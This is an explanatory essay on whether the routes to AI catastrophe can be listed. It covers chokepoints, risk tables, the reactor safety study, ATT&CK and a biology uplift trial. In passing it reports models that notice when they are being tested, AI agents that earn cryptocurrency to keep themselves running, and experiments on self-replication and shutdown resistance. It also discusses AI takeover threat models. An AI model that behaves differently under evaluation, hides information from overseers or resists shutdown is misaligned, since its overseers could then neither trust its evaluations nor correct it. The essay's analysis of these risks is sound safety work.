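# Whether the ways AI could cause catastrophe are few enough to list

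## The question and why it matters for safety testing

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities before release and rely on the results to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. Testers list the dangers they think matter, write tasks that probe for them, and run the model on those tasks. Researchers disagree about whether such a list can be complete. Some argue that any route by which AI could kill very many people or take lasting control must pass through a few physical bottlenecks, such as pathogens, weapons materials or computing hardware, so people can list the routes and guard them. Others answer that a system better at planning than its assessors will find routes that nobody listed.

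The dispute matters because a finding that an AI model is safe depends on how complete the list of tested dangers is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that leading developers typically test for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and a sudden loss of control over the AI itself. Passing these tests does not rule out other dangers. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that evaluators can test only for risks they anticipate, so they may miss whole categories of risk.

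Tests can also fail in a more familiar way, by missing something they were looking for. CeSIA gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft until someone connected it to suitable supporting software. More than 100 scientists and officials met in May 2026 at the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Its paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), concedes that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Some models can now tell when they are being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

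Better tests can reduce that weakness, but they do much less about a danger missing from the list, because nobody is testing for it. Past accidents help only a little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists identifying events without historical precedent among the field's unsolved problems, because databases of past incidents mostly record what drew public attention and cannot record what hasn't happened yet.

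### Pathways, chokepoints and lists

A harm pathway is a sequence of steps leading from an AI system, or a person using one, to a catastrophe. A chokepoint is an input or step that every pathway in some class must use, so controlling it blocks the whole class. Enriched uranium is the usual example. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, observe that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They add that nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on a material that is hard to do without. If one pathway in a class doesn't need the controlled input, controlling it may only send an attacker down that pathway.

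A closed list is presented as containing every pathway or category of its kind, and an open list as possibly missing some. Closed lists are possible in small worlds such as tic-tac-toe. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the person can search the game too. The entry cautions that the game stays small only while the player cannot act outside it, for instance by paying a bystander to punch the opponent.

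A list is closed if it is presented as complete, even if it leaves something out. In an earlier safety policy, the AI company Anthropic came close to claiming a complete list of the ways AI could cause catastrophe. For models that needed comprehensive testing, it committed to making a convincing case that its evaluations had left out no threat model carrying substantial risk. A threat model here is a combination of actor, attack route, bottleneck and type of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy 25% for the precision of its method, partly because the policy did not explain how anyone would make that case in practice. It is hard to see how anyone could make it without a general argument showing that the unlisted routes do not exist or do not work.

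### Three outcomes

Public discussion often uses the word "doom" for several different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that people in the industry trade estimates of "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but that some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people who give the same estimate may therefore expect different outcomes.

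A mass-casualty event kills very many people; Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk gives several million deaths as an illustration. Extinction means everyone dies. Takeover means a lasting loss of human control, which may involve few deaths. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition close to takeover, in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and people could get control back only at enormous cost, if at all. It notes that even when control can't be regained, the result will not always be extinction.

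Each outcome needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress how much an extinction claim has to establish. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster, so the claim must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Permanent disempowerment, their name for something close to takeover, can have a quite different shape: authority passes to AI systems, human influence wears away, and at some point no realistic way back remains. It need not begin with any acute disaster. (They also treat as a separate endpoint a collapse of civilisation that some people survive but from which humanity never recovers.)

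Suppose governments locked up every dangerous pathogen and all the equipment for making one. A group that wanted to start a deadly epidemic would lose the means to do it, and extinction by disease would be even less likely. But a government could still hand one decision after another to an AI system until its officials could no longer take them back. A list of guarded materials could therefore be complete for engineered epidemics and nearly useless against AI takeover. A list could also cover every way to cause extinction but miss ways to kill a million people, because killing everyone is much harder. This limits what any single study can settle. RAND's analysis of extinction, for example, counted only outcomes in which every human dies, as one of its researchers explained in Scientific American.

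### Three kinds of agent

The answer may also depend on who does the planning. In the most familiar case, a person supplies the goal and an AI supplies knowledge or labour. Assessors know a good deal about people, including what malicious ones have wanted and lacked in the past. This is probably why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that human misuse may be easier to evaluate than misalignment, in which an AI acts on its own in ways its makers did not intend. The paper adds that evaluating misalignment may prove intractable.

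An AI that acts for itself might be about as able as its assessors, in which case they could hope, given time, to think of most of what it would think of. I would not rely heavily on this, and neither does Arbital, which notes that a system less competent than a human overall can still surprise us by searching a part of the space of options that humans handle badly.

A superior optimizer is an agent that is better than its assessors at finding actions that achieve a goal. The comparison is always with particular assessors in a particular domain. In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine every move the program might make, but knows it will not knock over the board. A superior optimizer therefore need not be a superintelligence, which the Singapore scientists define as AI that can do any cognitive work far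 beyond human level. A system could be better than its assessors at planning how to break into computer networks and mediocre at everything else. The gap narrows if the assessors have capable AI of their own that they can trust.

### The two positions

The case for relying on chokepoints starts with what an attacker physically needs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers to a biological attack, but the attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how, the practical skill that people rarely learn from reading. Society can guard those steps now. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such safeguards plausibly work about as well however capable the models become and whether or not anyone can download them. On this view, a better plan does not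 supply a missing ingredient. Both works mainly consider human attackers, which fits the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Neither work claims a complete list of catastrophes or defends the stronger thesis that all routes to all three outcomes pass through a few guardable points. Kapoor and Narayanan even deny that AI itself has a physical bottleneck comparable to uranium, and they distrust any defence that relies on a single chokepoint.

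The opposing position starts from the limits of what the people writing the list can think of. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our own minds. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* concludes that, on complex real-world problems, an advanced agent will consider some possibilities, or whole classes of them, that humans did not think of, and that we should expect its best solution to surprise us. The physicist Michael Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He grants that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would all constrain a superintelligence, but argues that it might still act in some decisive way that humans cannot predict, because its intellect is so far superior to theirs. Nielsen also worries that such a system might quickly uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and easily made technologies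 capable of ending humanity, which humans could then use. This position assumes only that the laws of nature permit more than the people writing the list know about, not that an AI could break those laws.

The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. A person can believe both that chokepoints will stop human attackers for years and that they would not stop a superior optimizer. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* acknowledges that its approach could fail if the path to catastrophe became cheap, local, fast and hard to detect. Much of the disagreement is about how long the necessary inputs will stay scarce and visible, and for which agents.

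### What follows for testing and defence

If the chokepoint view is right, assessors can check which inputs the plans share and whether the safeguards on those inputs work, without having to foresee every plan. A test showing that a model cannot help anyone get past a particular safeguard would then be evidence about thousands of plans that nobody has written out. A model that failed a test would also be less alarming, since an attacker would still have to obtain the material. Money should then go to measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials.

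If the open-list view is right, a clean set of results supports only the much narrower conclusion that the model did not show these abilities under these conditions. Confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from evidence about the system's goals, limits on what it can reach, or people's ability to stop it. Defences that work without advance knowledge of the threat also become more valuable. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is partly a defence of this kind, so Kapoor and Narayanan's case for it makes sense even to someone who rejects their view of AI.

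Assessors who treat an open list of catastrophic risks as closed may clear a system that then does something they never tested for, and after a takeover they might get no chance to correct the list. The opposite mistake may lead them to block useful systems for no gain in safety. Kapoor and Narayanan take the second mistake seriously because restrictions based on anticipated harms fall on companies and users who have done nothing wrong, and each new technology can become a reason for more restrictions. How to weigh the two mistakes depends partly on how soon a superior optimizer is likely to exist.

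### How able AI is in late 2026

AI already outperforms specialists in some technical domains. Researchers have found that leading models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, according to the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, and several developers say their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. On one virology test, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored above the human experts who had taken it. But a high test score doesn't show that a model can help someone succeed in the laboratory. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* cites a randomised laboratory trial in which AI help showed signs of being useful on specific tasks but had no significant effect on completing the three core tasks together. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what current models could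 do.

AI's cyber abilities have advanced faster. The Singapore scientists single out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as significantly better at cyberattacks, and they report that many people expect comparable systems to spread and cause disruption within months. They also describe AI agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

None of this yet amounts to a system that can outplan humanity across the whole real world. In July 2026, the Singapore scientists judged that AI was not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, and they regarded the experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about parts of the problem. Developers have released stronger models since then. There is also no agreed point at which to start worrying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main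 gaps in the evidence on loss of control, and says it is difficult to determine how likely a model must be to undermine human control before safeguards should be mandatory.

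## What counts as one pathway: broad categories and concrete plans

In a thought experiment, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo imagined that people could magically prevent any artificial general intelligence (an AI roughly as capable as humans across most kinds of thinking) from using certain techniques to take over the world. Ngo asked how many techniques they would have to forbid before the overall risk fell noticeably. The first was self-replicating nanotechnology, because an AI would need some way to act on the physical world without humans, and foreseeable robots are nowhere near able to maintain a civilisation. But that ban would cause little delay if the AI could still manipulate people, so Ngo also forbade extreme persuasion. The remaining routes to takeover were military, political and economic power.

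One reader replied that the list can be very short if its items are broad, and that a single ban on the AI doing anything at all would be enough. Another reader asked what each item would cover. Does a ban on nanotechnology cover genetic engineering, or selective breeding? Does a ban on persuasion stop an AI from paying an online shop, since the payment persuades the seller to post the goods?

The number of pathways depends on the level of description. "Engineered pandemic" is one harm category, but it covers an indefinite number of attack plans, each with its own people, places and steps. Someone who says the routes are few and someone who says they are endless may be counting different things. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, were a surprise as a plan but fit an existing category. Whether that surprise counts against a list depends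 on whether the list was supposed to contain categories or plans.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Engineers met this problem long before anyone worried about AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer becomes one line in a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of lines:

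R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The analyst sorts the lines by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The result is a curve showing how likely the damage is to reach any given size. The analyst doesn't multiply probability by damage, since that would give a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same value as the certainty of one death, and few people would regard them as the same risk.

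The analyst chooses the number of lines, N. Kaplan and Garrick point out that their "scenarios" are really categories, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They ask only that categories not overlap, so that nobody counts the same event twice. Merging two lines lowers N by one but leaves the plant exactly as dangerous, so the length of the list is not evidence of the size of the risk.

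Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear power plants. Critics had argued that any written list is finite while the possible scenarios are infinite, so people should worry about the scenarios the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but denied that it was a reason not to build reactors. Every alternative has unlisted scenarios too, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to choose one option over another.

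Kaplan and Garrick then added a line called "other" to the table. By definition, it contains every scenario that the rest of the table leaves out, which makes the table logically complete. They concede that this looks like a trick, but say that it replaces an emotional question about the unknown with a request for a probability, which evidence can inform. The fact that no "other" scenario has happened yet is always available as evidence.

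The strength of that evidence depends on how long people have been watching. If unlisted accidents happen at an average rate of f per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is about e^(−fT). By 1978, the United States had about 300 reactor-years of experience with large commercial reactors. The chance of such a clean record would have been only 5% if unlisted accidents happened once every 100 reactor-years, and 74% if they happened once every 1,000. So the record was good evidence against frequent unlisted accidents but weak evidence against rare ones. For an AI that can outplan its assessors, T is close to zero, so a clean record would leave the analyst's initial probability almost unchanged.

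Kaplan and Garrick's count is also flawed. They say the number of past "other" events is zero because any such event would already have its own line on the list, but this makes the count zero however often surprises happen. A fairer test would be to freeze the list on some date and count the lines people later had to add.

Even a well-estimated probability for the "other" category doesn't help anyone block a specific pathway, because the category doesn't identify an ingredient to secure or a step to interrupt. At most, a high probability is a reason to keep general reserves, such as emergency plans and spare capacity.

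### The dispute over the reactor study

The Reactor Safety Study tried to calculate how often a reactor core would melt. Its analysts drew event trees, which trace what could follow from a fault, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. A real plant may have billions of paths through these diagrams. The study kept a relatively small number that its analysts thought mattered, each a combination of failures leading to a melt. Engineers call the smallest combinations sufficient to cause a melt minimal cut sets.

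Three years later, a group of seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, examined whether this selection was good enough. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that completeness "in a mathematical sense" is conceptually impossible for such trees. They wrote that the important thing is to be able to show with reasonable assurance that the omissions contribute little. They considered an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. This standard is more useful than completeness because evidence can show whether an analysis meets it.

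The group still could not agree on whether the study met it. Since the study was published, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Some members also argued from the operating record. The calculated melt rate was less than a hundred times below the upper limit implied by that record, so if the study had missed a major danger, early signs of it might have begun to appear. None had, with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but probably not by ten. Some in the group admitted that they still worried a missed danger would be found. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system well enough to be confident that the total risk, known and unknown, was far below the limit from the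 operating record.

The reviewers could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the regulator, the NRC, withdrew any past endorsement of the study's Executive Summary. A later report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, optimistic by a factor of less than four.

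Lewis and colleagues also complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's finding that small leaks, disturbances to normal operation and human error were important contributors to the risk. This complaint has held up better than the argument about completeness. In March 1979, a combination of all three melted part of a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant, when a disturbance occurred, a relief valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments.

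The reactor case applies only partly to AI, because a malicious person or a scheming AI, unlike a valve, might look for a path that the analysts left out. The argument that a large unlisted danger would already have caused near misses is much weaker when an opponent chooses the path and has a reason to hide it.

### ATT&CK, a list with opponents

In computer security, where opponents do choose their routes, the American non-profit research organisation MITRE has maintained a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour, called ATT&CK, for more than a decade. ATT&CK's head, Adam Pennington, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that it began as a spreadsheet of what real attackers had done, so that the people playing attackers and defenders in exercises could talk to each other. Tripwire's *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020) explains that in ATT&CK, a tactic is what the attacker is trying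 to do and a technique is how the attacker does it. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and each way of getting in is a technique.

O'Reilly's *What Is the ATT&CK Framework?* gives the size of the first version, and MITRE's release notes for *Updates* (2020) and *Updates* (2026) give later counts for Enterprise, the part of the catalogue that covers organisations' networks:

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
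|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9 | 96 | none |
| October 2020 | 14 | 177 | 348 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

The number of tactics has grown by two-thirds since 2015, while the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques has grown more than sevenfold, to 706. The difference has been even greater since October 2020, with one new tactic, 50 new techniques and 131 new sub-techniques.

Four of the six additional tactics came from reorganizing existing material and didn't require anyone to discover a new kind of goal. In 2018, MITRE created the Initial Access tactic to cover material from a sister catalogue about what attackers do before and during a break-in. In October 2020, two more tactics replaced that catalogue altogether. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which added one more.

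The techniques show how much a count depends on the level of description. In July 2020, MITRE regrouped its entries, although attackers had hardly changed what they did. The number of techniques fell by 41%, from 266 to 156. The same release introduced 272 sub-techniques, so the total number of entries rose by 61%, to 428.

AI has so far fitted into the existing scheme. The October 2026 version added AI-focused techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but no new tactic. This supports the view that new tools mostly produce new plans within old categories. But the scheme covers only intrusions that people have noticed and reported, so it omits methods that nobody has used or detected.

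The catalogue lists 44 mitigations, many of them useful against several techniques, and more than 700 ways of attacking. Between April and October 2026 it gained five techniques and four sub-techniques, while the number of mitigations did not change. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to defend against plans without listing them all. But the catalogue also has 703 detection strategies, which describe how to notice an attack, and their number grew along with the number of attacks. The count of 44 also depends on how broadly each mitigation is worded, and a single broad one can mean years of work for a large company.

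### Taxonomies of AI risk

Lists of AI risks vary just as widely in length. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for existing classifications, extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 documents they found, and sorted them into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use. The 1,725 risks are not all separate ways for things to go wrong, because the same danger often appears under several names. One name, such as "privacy", can also refer to quite different dangers.

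The seven domains can be a poor guide to preventing mass deaths because they are very coarse, even if they sort AI risks as a whole sensibly. A single subdomain covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. It groups biological, chemical and nuclear weapons with malicious software, although the people who guard against them work in different agencies and watch different materials. Loss of control through gradual delegation is listed elsewhere, near overreliance on chatbots.

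Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause, asking whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. They coded responsibility as "other" for 21% of the risks, because the source was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. This category is more informative than Kaplan and Garrick's "other" because it contains specific risks that readers can examine. These entries suggest that many of the risks people have already described don't fit neatly into either human misuse or rogue AI.

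The repository also gives a rough check on whether individual lists are complete. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included risks to the welfare of AI systems themselves. So most of these lists leave out at least one risk that another group of experts thought worth including. Combining them fills those gaps but cannot reveal a danger that all the groups overlooked.

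Chin works at a different level, turning each of six categories of catastrophe into a pathway. The categories are the three that developers usually test for, plus gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway runs from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the way earlier overviews divided up the subject fairly subjective, and chose these six categories because people commonly discuss them, so the number six reflects how many topics the literature covers.

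Chin also describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intended, whether a human or an AI causes it, and whether it has one cause or many interacting ones. Six of the dimensions have two settings and one has three, which makes 192 possible combinations. Many of these may not match any real risk, but a grid like this can help people notice combinations that nobody has discussed, which a list of familiar topics can't do.

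Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, distinguish typologies, which are derived from concepts, from taxonomies, which are derived from data. They strongly recommend that AI companies use both to organise their thinking. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett also warn that a taxonomy based on little data can seem more complete than it is. ATT&CK draws on a long record of real intrusions, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

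### Lists built from effects

An analyst can ask what a catastrophe would have to do to people, instead of what might start it. Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues take this approach in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), sorting scenarios by the critical system that fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Critical systems are those that human survival depends on, from the working of our bodies to ecosystems and the technology that supplies food and power.

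This approach groups causes that a list of threats would separate. A huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests. A country with large food stocks, or a way of producing food with little sunlight, would be better prepared for all three, and for a fourth cause that nobody has thought of. Such defences are threat-agnostic, meaning they work without anyone knowing in advance which threat will occur.

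Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide a disaster into three stages in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020): how it starts, how it becomes global, and how it reaches everyone. The matching layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience. The last stage is the most useful for making a complete list, because there are few ways to reach every human being. The cause may be present everywhere at once, something may carry it from group to group, or an agent may deliberately seek out the survivors. A disaster can also kill people indirectly, by ruining the habitat they need or the abilities they rely on to survive.

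A list like this can come close to completeness because it divides up the logical possibilities, so nobody has to imagine every cause. However, it covers only extinction, not takeover, and some items are more informative than others. A government that reads "Something carries it from group to group" knows to think about isolation and travel. "An agent seeks out the survivors" is also a single item, but it includes every plan a superior optimizer might devise, so the difficulty of anticipating those plans remains.

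### Movie plots and untestable categories

If plans are endless, preparing for particular ones looks wasteful. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued this about terrorism in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005). A movie-plot threat is a vivid, detailed scenario that a screenwriter might invent. Schneier argued that officials were spending money on such scenarios, and that this helps only if they guess the plot correctly. If they guard the subway, attackers can bomb a bus. Schneier preferred to spend on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the attackers do.

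The argument is strongest where attackers have many roughly equal options and can easily switch between them. It is weaker where a plan has few substitutes, as when someone who wants a nuclear bomb cannot get the uranium. A vivid, detailed story can also feel more likely than the broad category that contains it, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

Yet a category without any concrete plans is hard to test. Before evaluators can test an AI model for "loss of control", someone has to turn the phrase into tasks for the model, such as copying itself to another computer or hiding information from an overseer, and each task assumes a particular way that control would be lost. Chin complains that people mostly describe extinction risk from AI in vague terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how a system would get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues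 describe a related problem in company safety policies. Most of these policies require the company to add safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, using ability as a stand-in for risk. When those levels are not tied to concrete accident scenarios, the company finds it harder to justify its safeguards or to judge how strong they should be.

The two complaints are compatible because they concern different uses of a plan. Schneier objects to buying defences that work against only one plan, while testers need specific plans as samples of a broad category. If a hundred invented plans all require the same controlled material, the control on that material is worth testing and paying for, even if none of the plans is ever carried out. If the next ten plans do without the material, the defenders learn that controlling it would not block the whole category. But the sample is limited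 by the imagination of the people who wrote it, and a hundred plans by similar people may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent plans.

### Complete, short and usable

A list meant to protect people must be complete, at least in the sense Lewis and colleagues used, so that whatever it omits adds little to the risk. It must also be short enough for people to guard against every item. For each item, there must be a measure they can take and a way to check whether it works.

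Meeting two of these is fairly easy. Kaplan and Garrick's table with its "other" line is complete and can be as short as anyone likes, but nobody can act on that line. ATT&CK's techniques are concrete enough to act on, but there are hundreds of them and MITRE adds more every year. Chin's list of six pathways is short and suggests specific measures, but Chin doesn't claim it is complete. Among the general schemes, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's comes closest to meeting all three. Its stages cover every extinction, and each points to a kind of defence, though "resilience" is still much less specific than an instruction. The ban on an AI doing anything at all arguably meets all three, since people could carry it out by never switching the system on, but they would then lose everything they built it for.

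Some narrower lists do meet all three demands, such as the list of materials for a nuclear weapon (enriched uranium or plutonium), which is complete for physical reasons. A comparable list for AI catastrophes would require an argument that every route in a category depends on a few inputs that people can find and control. Such an argument is plausible for some weapons, but the scarce input is much harder to identify for the routes left at the end of Ngo's list. An AI that gains political or economic power may need little more than people willing to deal with it.

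## The argument that mass harm needs scarce physical means

Nuclear weapons are the best case for guarding chokepoints, and some people extend the same reasoning to every way of killing on a very large scale, whether a person or an AI does the planning. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Killing very many people requires large physical effects.
2. Only a few processes produce effects that large.
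3. Each of those processes needs scarce materials, specialised equipment or skilled handling.
4. People can watch or control those needs.
5. So the routes to mass death are few enough to guard.

Different people defend different parts of this argument. Ngo's thought experiment began with the need for physical effects. AI developers act as if few processes are dangerous, testing mainly for help with a handful of weapon types. US law also reflects this assumption. The main federal list of dangerous biological agents and toxins has only 63 entries, and adding export controls brings the total to about 150, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

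Kapoor and Narayanan argue that attackers need scarce resources and that society can guard those resources. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, even though it has a commercial interest in showing that AI speeds up science. In describing its laboratory tests of GPT-5, it says that most advances in biology depend on running and repeating experiments, whereas people can check an idea in mathematics without one.

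### Two blocked methods and two thousand plans

Fault trees, which Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced in 1962, help show why the argument is attractive. Analysts call the failure at the top of the tree the "top event", which in the Reactor Safety Study was a melted core. According to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024), a cut set is minimal if preventing any one of its events would prevent the top event.

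A defender can invert the tree so that the top event is "the attack fails". A minimal cut set is then a set of blocked steps that together stop every route, but would leave a route open if any one were unblocked.

Suppose an attack has four stages, and attackers know ten methods for each of the first three but only two for the last. If a plan uses one method per stage, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 possible plans.

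| What the defenders block | Plans that still work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 |
| One of the ten methods at the first stage | 1,800 |
| Nine of the ten methods at the first stage | 200 |
| One of the two methods at the last stage | 1,000 |
| Both methods at the last stage | 0 |
| Both, but attackers find a third that nobody listed | 1,000 |

This attack has four minimal cut sets. Blocking all ten methods at any one of the first three stages would also stop every plan, but would take ten controls instead of two.

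The example also shows why some people worry little about clever planners. If an AI found 90 extra methods for each of the first three stages, the number of plans would rise to two million, but blocking both methods at the last stage would still stop them all. Defenders need a complete list of methods for only one stage, which is far shorter than a complete list of plans.

But they do need that one list to be complete. A single unlisted method at the last stage would make 1,000 of the original plans workable again, or a million of the AI's. An imperfect block is also weaker than it looks if attackers can keep trying. If it fails against one attempt in twenty, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 40%.

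The best stage to guard can also be the stage where AI help is most dangerous. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes bottleneck analysis as a search for the points where an intervention would best disrupt a chain of events, or where AI would give the greatest advantage. In the hypothetical attack, both descriptions fit the last stage. A developer should worry much more if its model produces a new method for that stage than if it produces ideas for the other three.

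All of this assumes that the tree is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts often disagree about the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers. If attackers can skip the last stage, blocking it achieves nothing, and the calculation does not show this.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence that skilled handling is a barrier comes from the randomised laboratory trial that *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* cites. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned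 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

The researchers set goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

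Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. AI did help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

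A gain of that size could matter more over a long process. Someone with a 50% chance of success at each of four independent steps completes all four about 6% of the time. A 1.4-fold gain at each step, to 70%, raises that to 24%. But the trial gave no sign of such compounding. The estimated gain for the core tasks taken together was only about 1.3-fold, and just as uncertain.

The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the Active Site team that ran the trial, expresses some confidence that AI had no large effect. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance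 of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

For the chokepoint argument, the low success rate in both groups matters more than the difference between them. Of the 153 participants, 144 did not complete the core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. The other nine did, so the barrier is not absolute, but the tasks were separate and partly simplified. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone in the trial could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project.

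The researchers supplied everything, so the trial is not evidence about scarce materials. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and a place to work, but could also take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help, or already have training. METR points out that the trial tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise could not, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run.

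### Evidence from newer models

The trial's models are now well over a year old, and some of the failures had nothing to do with practical skill. Researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) focuses on a task in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so practical skill looked like the obstacle.

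The notebooks are evidence against this. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, so the true success rate for the practical step could be lower. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of what had looked like a lack of skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They reasonably expect a future trial to show more benefit from AI, but we can't tell from this how much more.

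In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak object to treating practical know-how as one barrier. They argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills fairly quickly, but that expert judgement, such as working out why an unfamiliar procedure has failed, often takes years to develop. If they are right, the strength of the skill barrier depends heavily on whether AI can supply that judgement.

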